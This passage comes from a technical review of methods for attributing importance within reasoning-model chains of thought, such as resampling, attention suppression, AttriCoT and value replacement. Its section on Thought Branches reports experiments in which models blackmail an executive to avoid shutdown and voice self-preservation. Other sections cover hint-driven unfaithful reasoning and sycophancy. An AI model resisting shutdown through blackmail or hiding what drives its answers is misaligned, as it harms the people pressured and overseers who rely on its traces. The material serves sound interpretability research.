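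The hexadecimal problem shows why the two measures disagree. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. This is wrong because the leading digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over the next few sentences, fewer and fewer rollouts reach the correct answer. At sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal, and the share of correct rollouts rises sharply. The model then works through the conversion and the bit count until sentence 41, where it first gives 19 as the answer.

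If the investigator forces an answer right after sentence 13, the model can't give 19 because it hasn't done the conversion yet. Forced answering therefore identifies the calculations that produce the number as important. Resampling lets the model carry out the plan, so it identifies the sentence that made those calculations likely. Once the model has written the plan to convert to decimal, almost every rollout contains much the same arithmetic, and no single line of it changes the outcome much.

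Studying stored state requires both resampling, to find where the course of the computation was decided, and forced answering, to find where a result entered the text. The line that gives 419,430 in decimal may have almost no counterfactual importance and still hold a value that the model must use later.

The similarity filter probably did not create this contrast. Du and colleagues proved that, when "different" means any other wording, the shift with the filter equals the shift without it divided by (1 − r), where r is the probability that the model repeats the sentence. If the model repeats a sentence 80% of the time, a 5-point shift without the filter becomes a 25-point shift with it. The filter therefore raises scores most for sentences that the model nearly always repeats. Calculations are often such sentences, yet they still scored low. The identity also implies that leaving out the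 filter underestimates these sentences, whereas Bogdan and colleagues suggest that it may overestimate them.

The result for doubts has better support than the result for plans. Du and colleagues found that in correct traces from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty most often affected the answer. With thinking mode off, uncertainty and self-checking most often did. In incorrect traces, statements of the final answer were the most frequent influence in both modes. Du and colleagues used smaller models, split the text at blank lines and did not filter replacements, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

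### When removed content comes back

If the model doesn't propose converting to decimal at sentence 13, it may do so at sentence 15. Counterfactual importance would still count this as a rollout without the proposal, because it classifies rollouts only by the sentence that replaces the original. Reasoning models often restore missing content this way, which makes important sentences look unimportant.

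In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how persistently a sentence's content returns after resampling. They resample from the sentence and search the new text for its closest match. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from that point. The sentence's resilience is the number of times they must resample before its content stops reappearing. They also define a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where nothing similar to the sentence appears anywhere in the rest of the trace.

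They tested both on a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. They used different sentence categories because the task was different. These included planning, identifying leverage and self-preservation, which covers statements such as "My primary goal is survival."

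Under ordinary counterfactual importance, all categories scored about the same. Under the stricter score, plans scored higher, while self-preservation statements scored only about 0.001–0.003 nats. For comparison, a shift from 50% to 53% between two outcomes gives 0.002. Self-preservation statements also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements don't drive the blackmail, although they caution that the model's hidden states could still represent a self-preservation motive.

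The low score for self-preservation is more convincing than the high score for plans. If a rollout never mentions a plan to threaten the executive, the model very likely does something else in it. Keeping only these rollouts partly selects for the outcome, so the score may rise even if the original sentence had little influence. This problem is smaller for content, such as self-preservation, that can be absent from a trace whichever way it ends.

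### Edits the model could have written

Researchers can also use resampling to edit a trace. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage the behavior, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations at the chosen point and picked those that expressed the intended meaning.

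The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behavior. Choosing random positions instead of the most important ones gave similar results. An AI agent also wrote sentences while seeing the probabilities the model assigned to each token. These sentences had less effect than resampled ones, so picking likely words was not enough to match their effect.

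They then checked how often the model simply continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there, and repeated this check on MATH problems:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored, blackmail | Ignored, whistleblowing | Ignored, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

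In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones. But the inserted sentences changed its immediate plan about equally often, 62–65% of the time for off-policy sentences and 67% for on-policy ones. The difference in how often the model ignored a sentence therefore can't fully explain the much larger difference in outcomes.

On MATH the order reversed. The model ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled ones most often, although resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect (3.84 on a 0–5 scale, compared with 3.49–3.59 for the rest). The evidence for the advantage of on-policy edits is therefore strong for decisions but much weaker for mathematics, which most studies of stored intermediate values use.

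Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in slides for a talk on *Thought Branches*, suggest that models disregard off-policy sentences because unfamiliar text triggers error correction, as if the model judged a sentence to be "not me" or "not relevant". There is more evidence for "not relevant", since models seem to be poor at detecting edits to their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four large open-weight models that someone might have edited their reasoning and asked whether this had happened. The models did only slightly better than guessing, and no better with their own traces than with those of other models. Without the warning, they performed at chance.

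The same models did notice irrelevant steps. When Napa and colleagues told them that one step had been added and asked which, they found an irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. They located paraphrased or deleted steps less than 10% of the time. A model might still react to foreign text without being able to report it, but these results suggest that a handwritten sentence fails mainly because it doesn't fit what the model is doing. For example, "Actually, I'm not sure about this" doesn't identify a problem, whereas in one of the resampled sentences, "However, that's speculative", the model rejected a specific idea it had just written.

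These findings limit what researchers can infer from inserted text. In the corruption test by Lanham and colleagues, for example, another model wrote the mistake. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on the original sentence, or the model may have ignored or corrected the inserted one. A changed answer is easier to interpret because it shows that the model used the text at that point.

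Trace length can help detect repairs that don't show up in the final answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that insertions usually left final accuracy intact, but that random text often made the reasoning more than 50% longer.

On-policy editing can insert only what the model sometimes writes. If a model never gets a certain carry digit wrong, resampling won't produce the wrong digit, and the investigator has to write it in by hand.

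### Continuing a hinted trace without the hint

Macar and colleagues developed transplant resampling to find out what information a longer stretch of text carries. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They found 40 problems where the model chose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each problem, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

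They then pasted the first sentence of the trace into a prompt that had the same question but no hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an essay about the same experiments, illustrates the calculation. If the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time from an empty trace and 30% of the time after the first 8 of 30 sentences, those 8 sentences raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

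After the transplant, the model recomputes every hidden state from a prompt without the hint. Cached states therefore can't carry the hint's influence to later tokens, and the hint can influence the answer only through the wording of the pasted sentences.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the trace, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and each choice makes the hinted answer a little more likely. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

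The rise is weaker evidence for this than it may appear, because every trace in the experiment ended in the hinted answer, and pasting in more of a trace usually makes its final answer more likely, whatever produced the trace. The blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* describes pasting traces from the 14-billion-parameter model into two smaller ones. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, hinted traces raised the share of the hinted answer by 63 points, and correct traces written without a hint raised the share of the correct answer by 57. In Qwen3-1.7B, both increases were about 47 points. The post also reports that the original problem set contained duplicate questions.

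A better control would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. These should be easy to collect, because according to the same post, the original model gave the hinted answer about 30% of the time from an empty trace. If hinted traces gain support for the answer more steadily than these do, the difference would be due to the hint. For now, the rarer use of "Wait" is more direct evidence that the hint changed the reasoning. The nudged-reasoning essay provides more such evidence, because the sentences that most raised the probability of the hinted answer also tended to be the ones the hint had made more likely.

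*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that 87% of traces in which a model wrongly agreed with a user contained at least one highly important sentence, compared with 13% of correct traces. These sentences mostly came early, and the word "user" was ten times as common in them as in the important sentences of correct traces. Macar and colleagues found no such turning points, which may be because they excluded traces that mentioned the hint.

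Du and colleagues kept the hint in the prompt while they resampled. They asked Qwen3-1.7B whether the people who wrote 100 online posts had been in the wrong, with or without a hint that an expert thought they were not. Without the hint, 58% of traces contained a consequential step. With it, only 15% did, because almost every rollout reached the expert's answer wherever in the trace it started. Unlike a transplant, which measures the text's effect alone, resampling with the hint in place measures what the text adds to the hint.

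### Where resampling falls short

Resampling a trace of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 rollouts, and if each is half as long as the trace on average, the model has to write about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues used a design that needs fewer rollouts per trace to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate. They generated 500 traces for each version of a resume, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the share of "yes" answers by about 1 to 8 points, depending on the resume. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. These effects are averages over similar sentences, so a sentence in any one trace may have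 a different effect.

The similarity threshold is a particular problem for research on stored values. Two calculations that differ in one digit can have very similar embeddings, so the filter could discard exactly the replacements that contain a different value. Raising the threshold keeps more of them but also keeps rewordings that mean the same thing. For numerical problems, it would be safer to compare the values themselves, and in any case to repeat the analysis with several thresholds.

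The method also needs answers that vary, because every sentence scores zero if every rollout ends in the same answer. With thinking mode on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's traces were already likely to end correctly at the first step and stayed so throughout, compared with 24% with it off. Each rollout contains a full stretch of reasoning, so this result shows only that the model reliably works out the answer. It may need the text every time, so the result doesn't support Du and colleagues' claim that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

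For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that the model made no use of a sentence in the trace that contains it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression part by part. A strong model will reach the correct result from any point, so no step changes the distribution of answers. But in a given trace, the last step may combine values that the model wrote down earlier and can't obtain any other way. To find out whether the last step used those written values, the investigator has to keep the trace fixed and block later positions from attending to the sentences that contain them, as attention suppression does.

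## Measuring how each step depends on earlier steps in a single trace

Resampling lets the model rewrite everything after a chosen sentence. To find out which earlier units made a particular later sentence likely, the investigator instead has the model read the finished trace with one unit removed or hidden, without generating new text. The investigator then compares the probability of each later token with its probability in the intact trace.

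This takes much less compute than resampling, because a transformer can compute the probabilities for every position of an existing text in one pass. A trace of 144 sentences needs 145 passes, one for the intact trace and one for each sentence. If the trace has 4,200 tokens, the model processes about 600,000 tokens, around a fiftieth of the number it generates in a full resampling.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

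Bogdan and colleagues used a method of this kind called attention suppression. For each sentence in a trace, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. This removed later tokens' access to the sentence and to anything the model had computed while processing it. For each later token, they computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They then averaged the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens of each later sentence, which gave one score for every pair of sentences.

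On the hexadecimal problem, the highest scores fit the text well. Sentence 12, where the model decides to check its first answer of 20 bits, affected sentence 43, which gives 19 bits, and sentence 66, which attributes the difference to leading zeros. Sentence 32, where the decimal sum reaches 419,430, affected sentence 59, where the model accepts its recalculation as correct. This link across 27 sentences is notable because the trace had repeated 419,430 several times by then. These scores are local peaks in a single trace, so they are leads to follow up.

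The method assumes that a token's predicted probabilities capture what a sentence means, but a block that only made the model prefer "thus" to "so" would also raise the score. It also assumes that the block doesn't push the model into abnormal behavior, although training doesn't normally include such gaps. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared the scores with results from resampling, which needs neither assumption, and found a weak positive correlation.

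### AttriCoT

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removed units from the text instead of blocking attention to them. Their method, AttriCoT, doesn't need access to hidden states, only to the probabilities the model assigns to a given text. It works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into units x(1), …, x(S) and the model's output into units y(1), …, y(T). Wei and colleagues split the output at blank lines and merged neighboring pieces if there were more than 100.
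2. Remove one unit, run the model on the shortened text, and record the mean log probability of every later unit. Repeat this for each unit (leave-one-out).
3. For each output unit, fit a linear model that predicts its mean log probability from which earlier units are present.

The log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones. For a unit y(t) with n tokens, the measured effect is

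m(t) = (1/n) · Σ log P(token j of y(t) | everything before it),

where the sum covers the unit's tokens. Dividing by n keeps long units from scoring higher merely because they have more tokens. The linear model, which Wei and colleagues call a structural causal model, is

m(t) = γ(t) + Σ α(s,t) · [x(s) is present] + Σ β(τ,t) · [y(τ) is present] + error.

Each bracket equals 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if it isn't, and the second sum covers only output units before y(t). The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, and γ(t) is the predicted log probability when all earlier units are missing. Least-squares regression fits the coefficients to every run except the one in which y(t) itself was missing. The method allows a penalty on large coefficients, but Wei and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments.

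Suppose only two units come before the target unit. The target's mean log probability is −0.2 with both present, −1.4 without the first and −0.3 without the second. The scores are −0.2 − (−1.4) = 1.2 for the first unit and −0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.1 for the second. Removing the first unit makes each token in the target about 3.3 times less likely on (geometric) average, since e^1.2 ≈ 3.3. With single removals and no penalty, the regression always reduces to this subtraction. It also gives γ = −0.2 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −1.5, which is the predicted mean log probability with both units removed, a case that wasn't tested.

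Unlike the KL divergence, these scores have a sign. A negative score means that the earlier unit made the later one less likely.

The main drawback for studying stored values is that the score is averaged over all the tokens in a unit. A carry digit may be one token in a unit of 20. If its log probability falls by 4 nats and nothing else changes, the unit's mean falls by only 0.2, so the investigator should also look at the tokens that contain the value. A high score can be misleading too. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) warn in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* that removing an empty phrase such as "So, let's calculate step by step" can disrupt the text after it without affecting the reasoning. Removing a whole unit also takes away its number, topic and formatting together, so the score doesn't show which of them mattered.

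In the traces that Wei and colleagues studied, a unit's influence on later reasoning fell rapidly over the first few steps and then leveled off into a long tail. The prompt mattered most to the first units, then less, and then more again in the middle or later part of the trace. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model was checking its answer against the question at that point, but they haven't tested this.

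### When two units state the same value

Leave-one-out fails when the text contains the same information twice. Suppose one unit is "17 × 24 = 408", another is "so the total is 408", and a later unit uses 408. The later unit's mean log probability might be −0.2 with both earlier units present, still −0.2 with either one removed, and −3.0 with both removed. Both earlier units score zero, even though the later unit depends heavily on the number they contain.

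This problem is common because reasoning models often restate results. It also affects attention suppression, because blocking one mention leaves the other readable. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same failure in groups of cooperating AI agents. When every agent had an identical copy, leave-one-out scores collapsed because the copy could always do the removed agent's work. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) shows how to approximate all leave-one-out scores with a limited number of model calls, but the approximations would have the same problem.

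Removing two units at once (leave-two-out) solves this problem for a single pair. If the regression also includes the log probability of −3.0 with both units removed, each unit scores 1.4, half of the total drop of 2.8. But the fit is poor. A linear model can't represent that either unit is enough, so it predicts an impossible log probability of +0.5 with both units present.

An equal split of credit is also ambiguous. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes this point about the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could be added. Two identical contributors get ½ each although either could replace the other, and two contributors that each supply half of the result would get the same scores. The investigator should therefore report the effects of removing each unit alone and both together. If removing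 either unit alone has no effect but removing both has a large one, the units are redundant.

Wei and colleagues tested a version of AttriCoT that also removes one random pair of units for every unit in the trace. A trace with 100 units has 4,950 possible pairs, so 100 random pairs have only about a 2% chance of including any particular one, and this version is unlikely to find most duplicates. An investigator who already knows which value to look for can do better by searching the trace for every mention of it and removing them all at once.

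Attention weights don't fall to zero when the text repeats itself, but attention-based scores spread importance over the repeated units, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). The resulting rankings look stable but don't show which information the model needs.

### What perturbation curves can validate

Nobody knows the true dependencies in an ordinary trace, so researchers usually judge attribution methods by perturbation curves. Wei and colleagues ranked the units before each output unit by attribution score, removed them one after another from the top of the ranking, up to 20% of the total, and plotted how far the output unit's mean log probability fell. A larger area under the curve means the method ranked the more influential units higher.

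They used four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets, covering school and competition math, graduate-level science, exam questions from many subjects, and logic puzzles. They compared AttriCoT with their own implementation of the KL measure by Bogdan and colleagues, with language models that they asked to rank the units, and with a shortcut that changes attention in a single layer. These are the areas for GSM8K, the school math problems:

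| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single removals | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT, with random pairs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| KL divergence | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best prompted ranking | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention in one layer | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

With single removals, AttriCoT beat the KL measure in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, though the two were close on logic puzzles. Adding random pairs improved the GSM8K results by less than 1%. The KL version in this comparison also removed units from the text, so the comparison doesn't test whether removing text is better than blocking attention. The table row is for a version without the logarithm, which worked better than the version with it.

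These results favor AttriCoT partly by design, because the curves use the same kind of removal and the same log probabilities as the method. AttriCoT's top-ranked unit is the one whose removal lowers the log probability most, so no other ranking can beat it at the first step of the curve. But the later steps test whether the effects of single removals predict the effect of removing several units together.

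The curves depend only on the ranking, so they can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right. They can also miss redundancy. If leave-one-out ranks both copies of a value low, the test may never remove them, and the mistake shows up only if a competing method ranks them higher. The curves also can't show that the model relied on a unit in the original run, because a trace with a fifth of its units missing may be text the model would never produce.

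One-at-a-time removal has also done worse in other tests. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deleted the top-ranked prompt tokens and measured how quickly the probability of Qwen3-8B's whole response fell, with lower scores being better. On competition math, a perturbation baseline scored 0.380 and the paper's own method scored 0.232. On a task that requires following a variable through ten assignments, the scores were 0.466 and 0.140. These results may differ from *AttriCoT*'s because *DeltaTrace* scored the prompt, while *AttriCoT* scored mostly reasoning.

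### Gradients instead of removal

A gradient measures how much the output would change if the investigator changed an input very slightly. It is cheap to compute, but it can also be zero for redundant information. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Wang, Liu and Ren applied them to reasoning traces. If F is the model's prediction of the correct answer, x is a token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) and x′ is the embedding of a padding token, the score of entry i is

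IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) da.

To see why the path matters, let F(u, v) = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v), where u and v run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). F reaches 1 if either input does, so u and v behave like two copies of a value. The gradient with respect to u is 1 − v, which is zero when both are present, and removing u alone doesn't change F either. But if both inputs move from 0 to 1 together, the average of 1 − v along the path is ½, so each copy gets a score of ½, as it would with Shapley values. However, most points along the path blend real and padding tokens, and the model was never trained on such blends.

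Wang, Liu and Ren split traces into segments at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and calculated each segment's strength and consistency from its token scores. Strength is the sum of the scores' absolute values divided by the square root of the number of tokens. Consistency is the absolute value of the scores' sum divided by the sum of their absolute values. For example, a segment with token scores of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0 has a strength of 0.6/2 = 0.3 and a consistency of 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. They use absolute values because a wrong attempt can lower the probability of the correct answer and still be a necessary step towards it.

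In traces from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 30–40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. The strong segments with mixed signs raised the model's confidence in the correct answer more than other segments did, as measured by forced answering. This supports the ranking, but the rest of the trace could still contain values the model uses. The scores also concern only the final answer, so an investigator who wanted to know what an intermediate step relied on would have to recompute them with that step as the target.

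DeltaTrace, a method from Liang and colleagues, replaces gradients with exact differences between two runs, one on the original text and one with the chosen tokens masked. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both can differ between the runs. Suppose a weight is 0.2 in the masked run and 0.6 in the original, while a value is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original. Their product is then 1.6 higher in the original. Gradients computed at the original text predict a difference of 3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. DeltaTrace uses the averages of the two runs and gets the exact difference, 2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. Applying such rules backwards through the network gives every masked token a signed share of the total change. DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. It explains a response in terms of its prompt, but an investigator could treat the first part of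 a trace as the prompt and a later unit as the response.

### Direct and total effects

In the hexadecimal trace, the model adds five products and uses their sum to count the bits. If the investigator removes the first product but leaves the sum in place, the probability of the bit count should barely drop. But if the model had written a different product, it would have computed a different sum and perhaps a different answer. The product therefore has a large total effect on the bit count, mostly through the sum, and only a small direct effect.

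Bogdan and colleagues describe attention suppression as measuring direct effects. This is accurate in that the text stays the same, but the hidden states of the sentences in between change because those sentences can no longer attend to the blocked one either. Removing or masking a unit also changes the hidden states of the units in between. A narrower intervention would block attention to the earlier unit only from the later unit under study.

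| Procedure | Influence that it measures |
|---|---|
| Block attention only from the later unit | What the later unit reads at the earlier unit's positions |
| Suppress attention from all later tokens, or remove the unit | The same, plus influence through hidden states in between |
| Resample everything after the unit | All influence, including changes in the text in between |

Some methods estimate indirect influence without generating any text, by multiplying scores along paths. Suppose unit B gets 0.8 of its influence from unit A, and unit C gets 0.9 from B and 0.1 directly from A. The total influence of A on C is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. With ten units between two others there are 1,024 paths, but a matrix formula sums them all. If W is the matrix of pairwise scores and I is the identity matrix, the total is W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹. The series is finite because influence only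 runs forward in the text.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, used this formula to trace answers back to the prompt. They tested it on math word problems with added irrelevant sentences, so they knew which sentences the model needed. They counted a needed sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. Adding the indirect paths raised coverage from 19–26% to 42–44% across four models when the scores came from removing single sentences. It made much less difference with integrated gradients, and coverage fell slightly on two of the models. The measure assumes that all needed sentences matter about equally, which may not be true.

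*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of counting every path, using a model that reads both images and text. In one example, the important part of the picture was a police officer's cap. It ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by its strongest path, and 2nd by the sum of all its paths.

Multiplying scores along a path requires strong assumptions. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that each unit's incoming influence adds up to one. Scores of 1.2 and 0.1 become 0.92 and 0.08, but so do 0.012 and 0.001, even though neither earlier unit has much influence in the second case. Multiplication also assumes that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C. This is false if A says "4 boxes of 6 apples", B says "24 apples and 15 pears", and C doubles the pears, because C uses only the part of B that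 doesn't depend on A. Splitting the text into smaller units makes this error less likely.

In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) built paths from attention weights and kept only those leading to the answer. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in Qwen3-4B-Base's solutions to school math problems while the model regenerated the text. Blocking the tokens with the most flow along these paths changed 45.9% of answers, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least flow. High-flow tokens were often punctuation, line breaks and recurring symbols. These tokens may hold summaries of the preceding text that later positions use, but blocking them could also disrupt the model's writing in general. Attention weights also don't show what information one position gets from another.

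Another approach is to trace influence back one step at a time. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) does this for conversations in which a model uses tools over many turns. Scoring all earlier turns in one pass found only 11–38% of the original sources, because the scores stopped at the nearest turn that restated the information. Repeating the scoring from each turn found this way raised the share to 82–94%. In many of these tests, a small open model analyzed conversations written by GPT-4.1, so the results show where the information was available but not which turns GPT-4.1 used.

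Tang and colleagues treat stopping at the restatement as a failure, which they call "provenance collapse." In research on stored state, the investigator often wants to find the nearest restatement, because the model may be reading the value there. Tracing further back shows where the value came from.

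## Changing a stored value to see whether the model uses it

An attribution score can show that a later step depends on the words "carry 2", but not that the model uses the 2 as a carry. Value replacement tests whether it does. The researcher changes an intermediate value in the text, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. A short program does the same calculation with the new value. If the two answers match, the model probably used the value as the text describes. Levy and colleagues argue that altering the state will change the computation that follows. With value replacement, the researcher also predicts what that change should be.

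Suppose a trace contains 17 × 24 = 408 and the next step is to add 100. If the investigator changes 408 to 418, a model that uses the written number will answer 518. An answer of 508 means the model got the original value from somewhere else, and an answer of 731 shows only that the edit disrupted the calculation. An importance score could be equally high whether the model answered 518 or 731. The test works best when many answers are possible, because a disrupted model is then unlikely to give the predicted answer by chance.

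### Long multiplication and grid paths

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on two tasks. The first was long multiplication. The trace works through one digit at a time, records each digit and carry, and then adds up the partial products. In the second task, the model gets a grid of numbers and has to find the largest sum along any path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The trace fills in a table of the best sums so far:

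best(i, j) = max(best(i−1, j), best(i, j−1)) + number(i, j)

The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when it wrote a trace. Without one, accuracy began to fall when both factors had three digits, and the model failed completely on larger factors. The model therefore needed the text it generated, which makes these good tasks for the test.

Zhu and colleagues first checked which parts of the trace were necessary. They removed every word from the multiplication traces, so that "3×8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3×8 4 2", and fine-tuned a model on what remained. It did about as well as with the full traces, and sometimes better. A model trained on this format evidently needs only the results, in a fixed order. But a model trained on the full traces might use the words. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers retrained the model instead of deleting words from an existing model's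 traces.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written digits and carries with vectors. Each single-digit multiplication became one special token with a vector of 20 entries, ten for the digit and ten for the carry. For "digit 4, carry 2", the entries for those two values are 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplication accuracy hardly changed. In the grid task, each vector stored larger numbers, and accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on 4 × 5 grids. They conclude that the form of a stored value matters less than its presence. However, they designed this encoding and trained the model to produce it, so the result doesn't show that a model would develop a different encoding by itself.

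### Changing one carry

In one of their examples, they changed the first carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4:

| Step | Original trace | With the new carry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 21: digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry 4 (edited) |
| 9 × 7 + carry | 65: digit 5, carry 6 | 67: digit 7, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 + carry | 34: digit 4, carry 3 | 34: digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 + carry | 59: digit 9, carry 5 | 59: digit 9, carry 5 |
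| Result | 59451 | 59471 |

The model wrote 59471, as the program predicted. In these traces, the second line reads "9×7=63, digit 5, carry 6", so the model has to read the carry from the line above and add it without writing the sum, 63 + 2 = 65. If the full problem is 8493 × 8877, the other partial products stay the same and the final answer should rise by 20, from 75,392,361 to 75,392,381.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on products of two four-digit numbers and on 4 × 4 grids. They changed one random value per trace, keeping the value's length and, for longer numbers, its first digit. In multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 answers (74%) matched the program's answer. Some of these cases were easy because the edited value was the stated final result, which the model only had to copy.

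The success rate was higher on grids, but this may be partly because some edits should not change the answer. In a 5 × 5 example from the paper, the second entry in the table of sums is 20. Changing it to 29 raises five later sums, but the answer is still 498 because the best path doesn't go through that entry, so a model that ignored the edit would also pass. Investigators can avoid this problem by keeping only edits that change the program's answer, or by comparing the later intermediate values too.

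### Why some replacements failed

Zhu and colleagues sorted the multiplication results as follows:

| Result | Number of traces | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,383 | The answer matched the program's |
| Shortcut error | 1,291 | The model skipped the written digits in an easy multiplication |
| Addition error | 767 | The model added the partial products incorrectly |
| Reconstruction error | 496 | A partial product didn't match the digits above it |
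| Copy error | 6 | A partial product didn't appear correctly in the addition |
| Other | 56 | |

Shortcuts accounted for about half of the failures, usually when one factor was 0 or 1. In 7967 × 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as predicted, but the model still gave 7,967,000 as the product. If the edited carry was the first one, the program would have given 8,057,000. The model had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1. The trace has the same format for every digit, so an investigator can't tell from the text which carries affect the product.

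The other errors are harder to interpret. A model that uses the new value but then adds incorrectly still counts as a failure. Some edits were also arithmetically impossible. The largest carry in long multiplication is 8, since 9 × 9 + 8 = 89, so a carry of 9 never occurred in the training data. Such an edit is strongly off-policy and may cause errors for that reason alone.

### How much computation fits between two stored values

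Zhu and colleagues tested how much the model could compute without writing anything down by merging neighboring entries in the 5 × 5 tables, which reduced 25 vectors to 9. The model then had to compare and add up to three times between one vector and the next, instead of once. They used linear probes to predict each vector from the hidden states just before it. With merging, the probes' accuracy hardly changed for sums of one or two digits but fell to almost zero for larger sums.

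They interpret this as a limit on the computation that can happen between two tokens, and suggest that small sums leave room for the extra work. But the numbers in the grid go up to 99, so one- and two-digit sums occur mostly near the top-left corner, where there is little to add. The test therefore doesn't separate the size of a sum from the amount of computation needed to produce it. Three comparisons and additions are also probably well within the theoretical depth limit, so the failure may reflect what this model learned from one pass through the training data.

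### Why a general model may behave differently

Zhu and colleagues trained their model on traces without mistakes, which may have taught it to rely on written values. Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained small transformers on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, with arithmetic modulo 97 (*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, 2026). If the data has no errors, a model can compute the last number correctly from either the written 18 or the first expression. Models trained on such data used the written number, perhaps because this takes one operation instead of two. When enough of the written numbers in the training data were wrong, the models learned to skip them. General models also learn from text that contains mistakes, so they may rely less on written values.

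A model trained on traces without corrections also has no examples of how to reject a wrong value. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own text. For 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own text. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap. Words such as "Wait" and "However" are rare in ordinary chat training data but common in traces from reasoning models, which could explain why reasoning models correct more edits.

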